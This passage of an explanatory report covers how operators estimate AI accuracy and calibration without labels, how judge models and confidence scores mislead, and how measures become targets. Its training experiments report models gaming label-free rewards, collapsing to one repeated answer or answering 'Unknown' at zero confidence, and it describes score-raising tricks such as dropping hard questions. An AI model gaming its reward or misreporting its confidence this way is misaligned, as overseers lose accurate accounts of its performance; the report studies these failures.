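A forecaster can also be consistent without being right. One that always gives 50% passes the check with the bill. A stricter check requires the chance of two events both happening to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The same forecaster fails this check, because it gives 50% for both happening instead of 50% × 50%, which is 25%. But a model with a coherent but false picture of the world passes both checks. If its forecasts are based on the false assumption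 that a party has a majority in parliament, the forecasts for all that party's bills can still be consistent with each other.

Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to find mistakes that two models share. They give both models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and this can be shown without knowing which claim is true. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim 10 times, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. The check then proves that the shared error rate is at least 6%.

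In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Without labels, that looks the same as a correct verdict. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a higher minimum from the models' verdicts alone. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and contradictions could prove that at least 11% were. The check is weakest for the models an operator would most like to use, because a model that seldom contradicts itself can still be wrong.

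### Models as judges

When outputs are long or have no single correct wording, operators often have a language model grade them. They then use the share of outputs the model approves in place of accuracy, although the model also makes mistakes.

A judge model's mistakes can reverse a comparison between two assistants. Suppose each assistant answers 1,000 questions, and the first gets 800 right and the second 700. The judge approves 95% of the correct answers from both. It also approves 40% of the first assistant's wrong answers and 80% of the second's, because the second assistant makes many of the same mistakes as the judge. In total, the judge approves 840 answers from the first assistant and 905 from the second, so the less accurate assistant gets the higher score.

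| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 760 | 665 |
| Wrong answers approved | 80 | 240 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |

An operator could correct for this by estimating how often the judge approves wrong answers from each assistant, but this requires a labelled sample from each. Bias towards familiar output is a known problem. Ding cites earlier research in which models preferred text they had written themselves, as do Gorbett and colleagues.

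Using several judges helps only with mistakes they don't share. Suppose three judges give a medical answer 7, 8 and 9 points out of 10. If it deserves 8, their average is right. If it deserves 3 because it gives a wrong dose that all three overlooked, the average is five points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so the disagreement between them can't be used to tell the cases apart. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves more generally that judges' scores cannot reveal an error common to all of them without outside evidence or further assumptions.

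Some researchers try to get more than a verdict from the second model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses the probabilities the second model assigns to each piece of the first model's answer to measure how unexpected that text is. The method is meant to catch confident mistakes, which the first model's own scores can't expose. It can work only if the second model doesn't also assign the mistake a high probability.

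Gorbett and colleagues later looked for signs of error in cases where two models agreed. They ranked accepted claims by how weakly the models' internal activity supported them. A shared error ranked as more suspicious than a correctly accepted claim 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking needed no further labels, but training the classifiers that read the internal activity had required some. On datasets not used in training, the methods they tested scored only 64% to 66%. That may be enough to decide which claims a person should check first, but not to calculate an error rate.

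### Borrowing calibration from another model

Another model can also help correct a system's confidence scores. In the earlier example from *Calibration without Ground Truth*, one forecaster predicts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half. These predictions average 40%, which contradicts a calibrated reference forecaster that always predicts 50%.

Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. These two are not, because the overall rate can't be both 40% and 50%. As with the inconsistent forecasts about a bill, a bettor could profit from the contradiction by betting on the event with the first forecaster and against it with the second.

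The correction has two steps:

1. Find all the pairs of forecasts for the two halves that would be compatible with the reference. In this example, they have to average 50%.
2. Choose the pair closest to the original forecasts. Measured by squared distance, that is 20% and 80%.

Kong and colleagues prove that if the reference is calibrated, this correction improves the expected Brier score whatever the pattern of outcomes. They also prove that such a guaranteed improvement is possible only if the two forecasters are not mutually calibrated. In the example, the score always improves by 0.01. If the event never happens in the first half of the cases and always happens in the second, the score falls from 0.05 to 0.04. If it always happens in the first half and never in the second, the score falls from 0.65 to 0.64, and the corrected forecasts still give the event a low probability where it always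 happens and a high probability where it never does.

Mutual calibration is also much weaker than calibration. If the reference forecast had always been 40%, there would have been no contradiction, and the method would not have changed the forecasts of 10% and 70%. Those forecasts might have been perfectly calibrated, but if the true rate was 40% in both halves, they had a calibration error of 0.30.

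Whether the correction helps depends on the reference. Suppose the reference gives a probability of 50%, but the event happens in 10% of the first half of cases and 70% of the second. The original forecasts were exactly right, and the correction raises their calibration error from 0 to 0.10. Kong and colleagues extend their proof to imperfect references, but the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, and it can disappear.

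They tested the method on chat-tuned language models, using each model's original version, from before the chat training, as the reference. Chat training tends to make models more accurate but overconfident. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, the results for two of the models were:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of the chat model | 0.149 | 0.261 |
| ECE after the correction | 0.050 | 0.143 |
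| ECE after temperature scaling with labels | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Accuracy of the chat model | 79.72% | 70.35% |
| Accuracy after the correction | 79.75% | 70.35% |

For Qwen, the correction worked nearly as well as temperature scaling with labels. For Llama, it removed less than half of the calibration error, even though Llama's reference was better calibrated than Qwen's (an ECE of 0.009, compared with 0.027). Kong and colleagues attribute Llama's weaker results to a reference that gave low confidence to unusually many answers, which made it less informative. A good reference therefore has to be well calibrated and also distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

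The result also depended on how finely the method rounds confidence scores before comparing two models. The default is to round to the nearest percentage point. Rounding to the nearest fifth of a point would have cut Llama's calibration error to 0.057 but raised Qwen's to 0.099. An operator without labels couldn't have measured which setting was better for each model.

The correction hardly changed accuracy because it mostly adjusts a model's reported confidence and seldom changes its answer. An operator could still use the corrected scores to estimate accuracy, since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE). On these figures, the estimate would be within 5 points of the true accuracy for Qwen and within about 14 for Llama, but the operator would need labels to know these limits.

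### Two simpler corrections

Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), a method that Kong and colleagues include in their comparison, also uses the original model as a reference. It applies temperature scaling to the chat model, choosing the temperature without labels by matching the chat model's confidence to the reference's. It uses only questions on which both models give the same answer, because the reference's confidence in a different answer is a poor guide to the chat model's.

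On MMLU, DACA reduced Llama's ECE to 0.036, slightly better than temperature scaling with labels. It reduced Qwen's only to 0.090, worse than the 0.050 of Kong and colleagues' method. Neither method was better for both models, so an operator without labels would have had to guess which to use. DACA also lacks a guarantee of improvement like the one Kong and colleagues prove.

SECL, short for Self-Calibrating Language Models, doesn't need a second model. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, rely on an earlier finding that language models are often better at judging an answer than at stating their confidence while they write it. The method works as follows:

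1. The model answers a question and states its confidence.
2. An unchanged copy of the model estimates the probability that the answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers.
3. The estimate for the chosen answer is compared with those for the alternatives, because models tend to agree with whatever answer they see.
4. If the result is far from the stated confidence, a small training step moves the stated confidence towards it.

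To save computing time, SECL does this only for a while after the type of question seems to change. Hedna and colleagues tested it on four small models with a stream of 2,000 questions about maths, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. ECE fell by 56% to 78%, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

Better calibration sometimes came with worse separation between right and wrong answers. For Phi 3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.251 to 0.110, but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 60% to 52%, hardly better than guessing. An operator sending the least certain answers to a person for checking would have been worse off.

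SECL also depends on the quality of the model's self-assessment. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-assessment with agreement between ten repeated answers, the ECE of one Llama model rose from 0.170 before training to 0.432. The model had learned to copy the overconfidence that repeated sampling produces. Hedna and colleagues chose the four main test models because their self-assessments were better calibrated than their stated confidence. Another model, Qwen 2.5-3B, did not meet this condition, and SECL brought no improvement.

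These corrections assume that the original model, or the model's judgement of its own answers, is a better guide than the system's own confidence. Testing that assumption takes labels. Kong and colleagues measured how many labels it takes to establish which of two models is better calibrated, comparing three chat models with their original versions on three tests. In eight of the nine comparisons, fewer than 200 labelled questions were enough on average, but the ninth took 750. Such a sample can show that the reference is better calibrated than the system, but the reference may still be poorly calibrated.

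## How oversight comes to optimise the score it can measure

Researchers usually test label-free accuracy estimates on systems that nobody has tuned to score well on them. Once a company bases decisions on such an estimate, its staff have a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it don't change the system's answers.

### From dashboard to target

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions and has no labels for the answers. It could end up working towards the wrong number like this:

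1. An engineer puts the model's average confidence on a dashboard as "estimated accuracy", because a new figure is available every day.
2. A manager wants to know when to worry, so the team sets an alarm at 90%.
3. The team starts to use the same threshold to approve new versions. When several versions pass, it picks the one with the highest estimate.
4. Developers notice which changes get a version approved and spend their time on those.

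The estimate ends up shaping the system it was supposed to check, even though nobody has to cheat and each step looks sensible by itself.

The pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This form doesn't explain why the measure fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and each can make confidence diverge from accuracy.

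An imperfect measure is the goal plus an error, so selecting for high scores also selects for large errors. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. A team that approves the version with the highest average confidence will tend to get one that is both more accurate and more overconfident than most.

In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is faster than the gauge was built for. Suppose past versions of a company's AI system had an average confidence between 75% and 90%, and the more confident versions were more accurate. That pattern is little evidence about the accuracy of a version with an average confidence of 99.9%, which may have a fault that gives every answer full confidence.

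Two quantities can rise together because they share a cause, in which case raising one directly does nothing for the other. Better training data may have raised both confidence and accuracy in the past, but a developer can also raise confidence by changing a setting that makes all the probabilities more extreme. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with automatic graders. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader may learn to favour length. Selecting answers by its grades then produces longer answers of the same quality.

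**Adversarial** failures can occur when other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. If a vendor knows that a hospital will buy any product with an ECE below 0.03, it can choose test cases that keep the score below that threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India began breeding cobras because British officials paid for dead ones.

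Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four effects to beat, because someone who knows how large the errors usually are can calculate how far to mark down a high score. Both are right, because marking down a high score makes it more realistic but doesn't make the measure exact. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal effect harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

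### Picking the best of ten versions

The regressional effect can be large even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose ten versions of a system all have a true accuracy of 85%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest estimate will therefore be about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points too high on average, or 89.6%, although that version is no better than the other nine.

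The effect grows with the number of versions, quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Versions compared | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

An approval threshold doesn't prevent this. If the company requires an estimated accuracy of at least 90%, a version with a true accuracy of 85% has about a 5% chance of passing. If developers submit ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

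Scores from a labelled test have the same problem, but a second test with new labelled cases would expose it, because a version that was lucky once is unlikely to be as lucky again. With average confidence, most of the error on a large batch comes from overconfidence, which is still there the following week. If the versions are equally accurate, the one with the highest average confidence is the most overconfident. It would get an estimate of about 89.6% again, and the team might take this as confirmation.

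Selection can still be worthwhile when the versions differ in true accuracy. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors again have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(16 + 9) = 5 points, and the best of ten looks 7.7 points better than the average version. Of this lead, 16/25 is real, so the winner is 4.9 points better than average and the other 2.8 points are error. The team has gained accuracy, but it can't calculate how much without knowing how far the versions differ and how large the errors are, and it needs labels to find that out.

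Majka and El-Mhamdi call this kind of case benign. They prove that if the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, stricter selection on the measure keeps improving the goal. But the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero among the cases that pass a very strict threshold. A strict threshold would therefore let through good versions, but the estimates would hardly help to rank them.

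They also construct a case with the opposite result, in which extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution and large errors coincide with low values of the goal. Stricter selection then drives the goal down to its minimum. The mathematics doesn't carry over exactly, because confidence and accuracy can't exceed 100%, but something similar can happen with software. Suppose one of 100 versions has a fault that makes it give the same answer to every question with full confidence. A team that chose the version with the highest average confidence would always pick the faulty one, compared with 1% of the time if it chose at random.

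### Better scores from the same answers

Developers can deliberately improve a system's score instead of waiting for a version that happens to score better. System B from the earlier examples got 480 of 500 answers right at 99% confidence and 420 of 500 right at 90% confidence. The table shows how three simple changes would affect its scores.

| Change to system B | Average confidence | ECE | Correct answers to 1,000 questions |
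|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.045 | 900 |
| Report 90% for every answer | 90% | 0 | 900 |
| Report 99% for every answer | 99% | 0.09 | 900 |
| Refuse the 500 less certain questions | 99% | 0.03 | 480 |

When system B reports 90% every time, each forecast equals the base rate. Users can no longer tell the answers that are wrong 4% of the time from those that are wrong 16% of the time.

Reporting 99% confidence for every answer is a crude way of rescaling confidence. It helps a team that has to raise average confidence but hurts one that has to lower expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers can also rescale confidence legitimately, for example by using labelled data to correct an overconfident model, but this doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

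Dropping the hard cases improves both scores. Even accuracy rises, from 90% to 96%, if the company counts only the questions the system answers. This may be a good policy if a person takes over the refused questions. If nobody does, customers get 420 fewer correct answers. Teams can also drop hard cases less openly, by leaving blurred scans or unusual languages out of the test data.

A team whose target is agreement with a second model could also train that model on the first one's answers. The two would agree more often, but the check would catch fewer mistakes.

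How much of this happens in practice is uncertain. Tools for the early steps exist, such as the accuracy estimate with automatic retraining in Dataiku's tutorial. The later steps, in which a company approves versions by such an estimate and its developers then work on the estimate alone, are inferred from the incentives, not from records of what companies have done. Experts in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a challenge, but their concern doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

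### Models trained on their own votes

The closest controlled evidence comes from language models trained without labels. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program rewards some of the attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. For maths problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Label-free methods instead reward the model for confidence or for agreeing with itself. In majority-vote training, for example, the model answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. A company could compute the average reward as a score in live use, and training is designed to maximise that score.

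He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its current majority answer. Each round of training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous round's model, where β is the weight of the penalty. If a round continued until it reached the best possible result, the new probability would be

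p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a probability of 40% becomes 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer gains probability just as fast as a right one.

The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes and that every round makes it more likely. The majority answer's probability then approaches 100%, while the combined probability of all other answers is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. This rate applies when each round reaches its best result. In practice, each round takes only one step towards that result, so convergence is slower.

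The formula helps to explain why such training often works at first. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 600 of 1,000 problems, and it gives its majority answer 70% of the time. On the other 400 problems, it gives the correct answer 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. Once training has converged, the model always gives its majority answer, so its accuracy rises by 14 points to 60% and its agreement with itself rises from 70% to 100%. The gap between agreement and accuracy grows from 24 points to 40.

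In their main experiment, He and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the correct answers. They tested both on problems from American maths competitions. At first, majority-vote training did at least as well as training with the correct answers. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. The rewards also became less accurate, agreeing less often with rewards based on the correct answers.

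He and colleagues tried to rule out a badly chosen setting as the cause. They varied four settings for five kinds of label-free reward, and performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

How the models failed depended on the reward. One method rewarded the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If each piece has a probability of 95%, a text of 10 pieces has a probability of 60% and one of 100 pieces has 0.6%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two methods rewarded low average uncertainty per piece, and the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty, which rewards probabilities far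 from uniform, deteriorated more slowly.

Another experiment tested whether training corrects mistakes or only makes the model surer of them. The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty instead of majority votes. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

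### Replications on other models

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, 2025) had already found the same rise and fall with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they trained it on the DAPO problems by majority vote, its accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then dropped, while a model trained with labels kept improving gradually. The label-free model peaked at about 75% of the labelled model's final performance. On two other training sets, its peak roughly matched labelled training.

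After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This strategy maximises the reward, because if a model always answers "42", all its answers agree and each earns a reward of 1. A company monitoring only agreement would have seen a perfect score.

Results also depend on the kind of model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and puzzles about graphs. Majority-vote training brought lasting improvement only to models with earlier extra training on mathematical text. A general-purpose Qwen model improved at science, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

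Rahman and colleagues changed this outcome by preparing the model differently. They first trained a small Llama model on 43,500 maths problems with fully worked reasoning, and majority-vote training then improved it. The improvement was larger when the model had already been trained on about 52 billion tokens (pieces of text) of mathematics. Training on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning didn't help. The researchers used only reasoning that led to a correct final answer, so the success of majority-vote training, which uses no labels itself, depended on labels at an earlier stage.

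### Why the number of problems matters

Small training sets seem to be safe. When He and colleagues trained their model for 600 steps, it didn't collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starts. In one version with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong at the start, yet the model still improved on competition problems outside the training set. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. The model's outputs also moved less from those of the original model than they did with 512 problems.

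Their convergence theorem can't explain the collapse, because it treats every question separately. If the answers to each question converged on the original majority answer, accuracy would level off at the share of majority answers that are right, which is 60% in the example above. Accuracy can fall much below that only if the majority answers change.

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. In a simplified mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers and its own parameters. One more parameter, which could represent a general leaning towards "yes", affects all the problems. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets all of it.

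As long as most problems are undecided, a slight leaning towards "yes" that arises by chance will strengthen itself. It wins a few more votes for "yes", the votes bring rewards, and the rewards increase the leaning. With a small training set, each problem settles on its own answer before the leaning has grown large. With a large one, the problems settle more slowly, and the leaning can pull all of them to the same answer. The critical number of problems is roughly

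N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × G)

where δ is the size of the original leaning, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and G is larger the less decided the model is at the start. Doubling λ therefore cuts the critical number to about a quarter. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of about 62%, the threshold was around 536 problems.

Peize Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network whose task was to determine whether three digits add up to more than three others. A version designed to have no shared leaning never collapsed, and adding a shared leaning back caused collapse. But predictions based on the network's state before label-free training were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The theory gives a plausible mechanism, but operators can't yet use it to work out how many problems are safe, and the network was far simpler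 than a language model.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining why training on majority votes so often works. Wrong votes on different problems can push the model's parameters in different directions and cancel out, so the damage depends on how far the errors push in the same direction, not on how many there are. Majority-vote training often recovers most of the improvement that correct answers would bring, but training with correct answers still produced better results in the paper's experiments.

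### Steadier methods and their limits

Several changes delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers once from the original model and kept them fixed during training. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. Training on only the one-third of the problems with the clearest majorities also delayed the decline. Another remedy was to stop training near the peak, which they located using correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174.

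Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, take the votes from somewhere other than the answers being rewarded. In one version, the model also answers a rephrased form of each question, and the majority answer to one form serves as the label for the other. In another, a slowly updated copy of the model does the voting. Training was stable in their tests, and the results for Qwen3-8B-Base included these:

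| Source of the reward | GSM8K (simple maths) | MATH500 (harder) | AIME 2024 (competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87.3% | 82.6% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 89.8% | 79.8% | 15.8% |
| Majority vote on the rephrased question | 93.7% | 81.2% | 15.1% |
| Vote by a slowly updated copy | 92.4% | 80.8% | 14.5% |

The label-free methods did better than training on correct answers on the easy problems and worse on the harder ones. Before training, the model scored only 28% on GSM8K, so much of the gain there may come from learning to present answers in the expected form. He and colleagues give this explanation for early gains in general. Rephrasing a problem also can't expose a mistake the model makes with both wordings.

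Not every model collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments either. One small Qwen model, which had already learned from another model's worked solutions, still had a reward accuracy above 80% at the end of training. Among seven models, those that lasted longer in label-free training also gained more from training with labels, so He and colleagues propose the time to collapse as a low-compute way to choose a model. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy, which is measured against correct answers, falls below 1%, so the indicator requires correct answers even though they describe it as requiring none.

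All these experiments rewarded confidence or agreement rather than calibration, so they resemble a company's attempt to raise average confidence more than an attempt to lower calibration error. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and most of the problems were in mathematics. Training also optimises a score much harder than picking one of ten versions does, so a company that only picks between versions could stay in the early phase, where confidence and accuracy rise together. It would need labels to know when that phase had ended.

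*Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains calibration itself without labels, on the same task the model has to perform, but like other label-free methods it needs an assumption about which answers are right.

### Training for calibration with correct answers

Grading against correct answers keeps the reward tied to accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knows, and the model's confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares ways of training Qwen3-4B on seven tests and concludes that reward-based training makes models overconfident, while training them to imitate example answers produces calibrated confidence. It recommends a round of imitation training after the reward-based training.

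Another solution is to include confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and use the reward

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for that answer, so the model loses reward for being confident and wrong or hesitant and right. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct. The best confidence to state is q = p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. The model therefore does best by giving its best answer and an honest confidence.

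They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. They removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third. In the table, separation is the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Separation |
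|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It also improved separation, which a model can't do by reporting the base rate every time.

This works only because the reward includes a separate term for correctness. The Brier score alone favours answers that are very likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example with ten possible answers. A model trained only to be calibrated can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it.

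Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards on four datasets, and on all of them the Brier score alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero. On their own modified version of HotpotQA, accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
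|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, which is negative if p is below 50%. The model then does better to give up on the question. Accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones, and some of the model's final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In effect, the model dropped the hard cases, even though every reward used the correct answer. This is more direct evidence than the majority-vote experiments of what can happen when calibration itself becomes the target.

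Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Stating an honest confidence has to give the highest expected reward, and that reward has to increase with the chance of being right. Rewards of this kind mostly kept accuracy close to the level achieved by rewarding correctness alone. One exception, which combined features of the Brier and logarithmic scores, led to 33% accuracy on the easy problems of a maths dataset, compared with 53% for rewarding correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same basic reward as Damani and colleagues but also draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

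Even well-designed training fixes calibration mainly for the kind of question it uses. Damani and colleagues trained a model for both correctness and calibration. On six other datasets, its ECE averaged 0.21, well below the 0.46 of the model trained for correctness alone. But an operator who used its average confidence to estimate its accuracy on new kinds of questions could still be wrong by as much as 21 points on average.

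## Deployed systems whose measured score parted from the outcome

The researchers in those experiments had the correct answers, so they could see a score diverge from accuracy. Once a system is in use, someone has to obtain the real outcome to detect such a gap. The documented cases therefore come from outside researchers, leaked files and companies explaining a mistake, and they can't show how often such gaps occur.

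A US health-risk algorithm and a theorem about medical prediction models concern calibration. The cases from Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic concern other proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the outcome that matters. No operator in these cases mistook average confidence for accuracy. The evidence for that error still comes from tests, such as the one on Telegram data.

### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

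Hospitals and insurers in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used products with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

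The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need. The software instead predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year, using the previous year's insurance claims and leaving out race. Predicting costs was the usual choice in the industry because sicker people generally have higher costs and insurance claims record those costs, while no single number measures health.

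Obermeyer and colleagues checked calibration by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. If the score means the same thing for both groups, their average outcomes should match.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic identification | 4.8 | 3.8 |

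Costs differed by only 3% or 4% between Black and White patients with the same score, so the score was well calibrated for cost across the two groups. But at the cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Checking the score against cost would not have revealed these differences, even with accurate and timely labels, because the labels recorded cost instead of health.

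Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and the way some doctors perceive Black patients.

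To estimate the effect on who gets help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is an estimate of who would qualify, not of how many people were refused help, because doctors also influenced enrolment. But the doctors corrected little of the bias, since Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores.

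The researchers found the bias because they had unusual access to the software's inputs, predictions and training target, and to patients' health records. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a different training target.

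### Predictions that change treatment

The researchers could use later illness to judge the health-risk score because they had found no sign that the programme changed those health measures much. Many medical predictions do change the outcome, because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk.

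In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to limit it to patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so only they continue to get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, and in the example radiotherapy doesn't help against slow-growing ones at all. The centre now treats only patients who don't benefit and withholds radiotherapy from those who would.

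The centre checks the model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result might look like this:

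| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast of survival | 60% | 40% | |
| Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the AUC rises. The patients who lost an effective treatment already had the worse forecast, so their deaths widen the survival gap between the groups and make the model's ranking look better. The model's average survival forecast doesn't reflect the extra deaths either. It stays at 50% because the tumours grow as they did before, while actual survival falls from 50% to 40%.

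A model's score can also fall because the model improved outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 people a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 a 10% risk. Doctors then treat the first group and cut its risk to 15%. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. An operator who withdrew the model for poor discrimination would remove a tool that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

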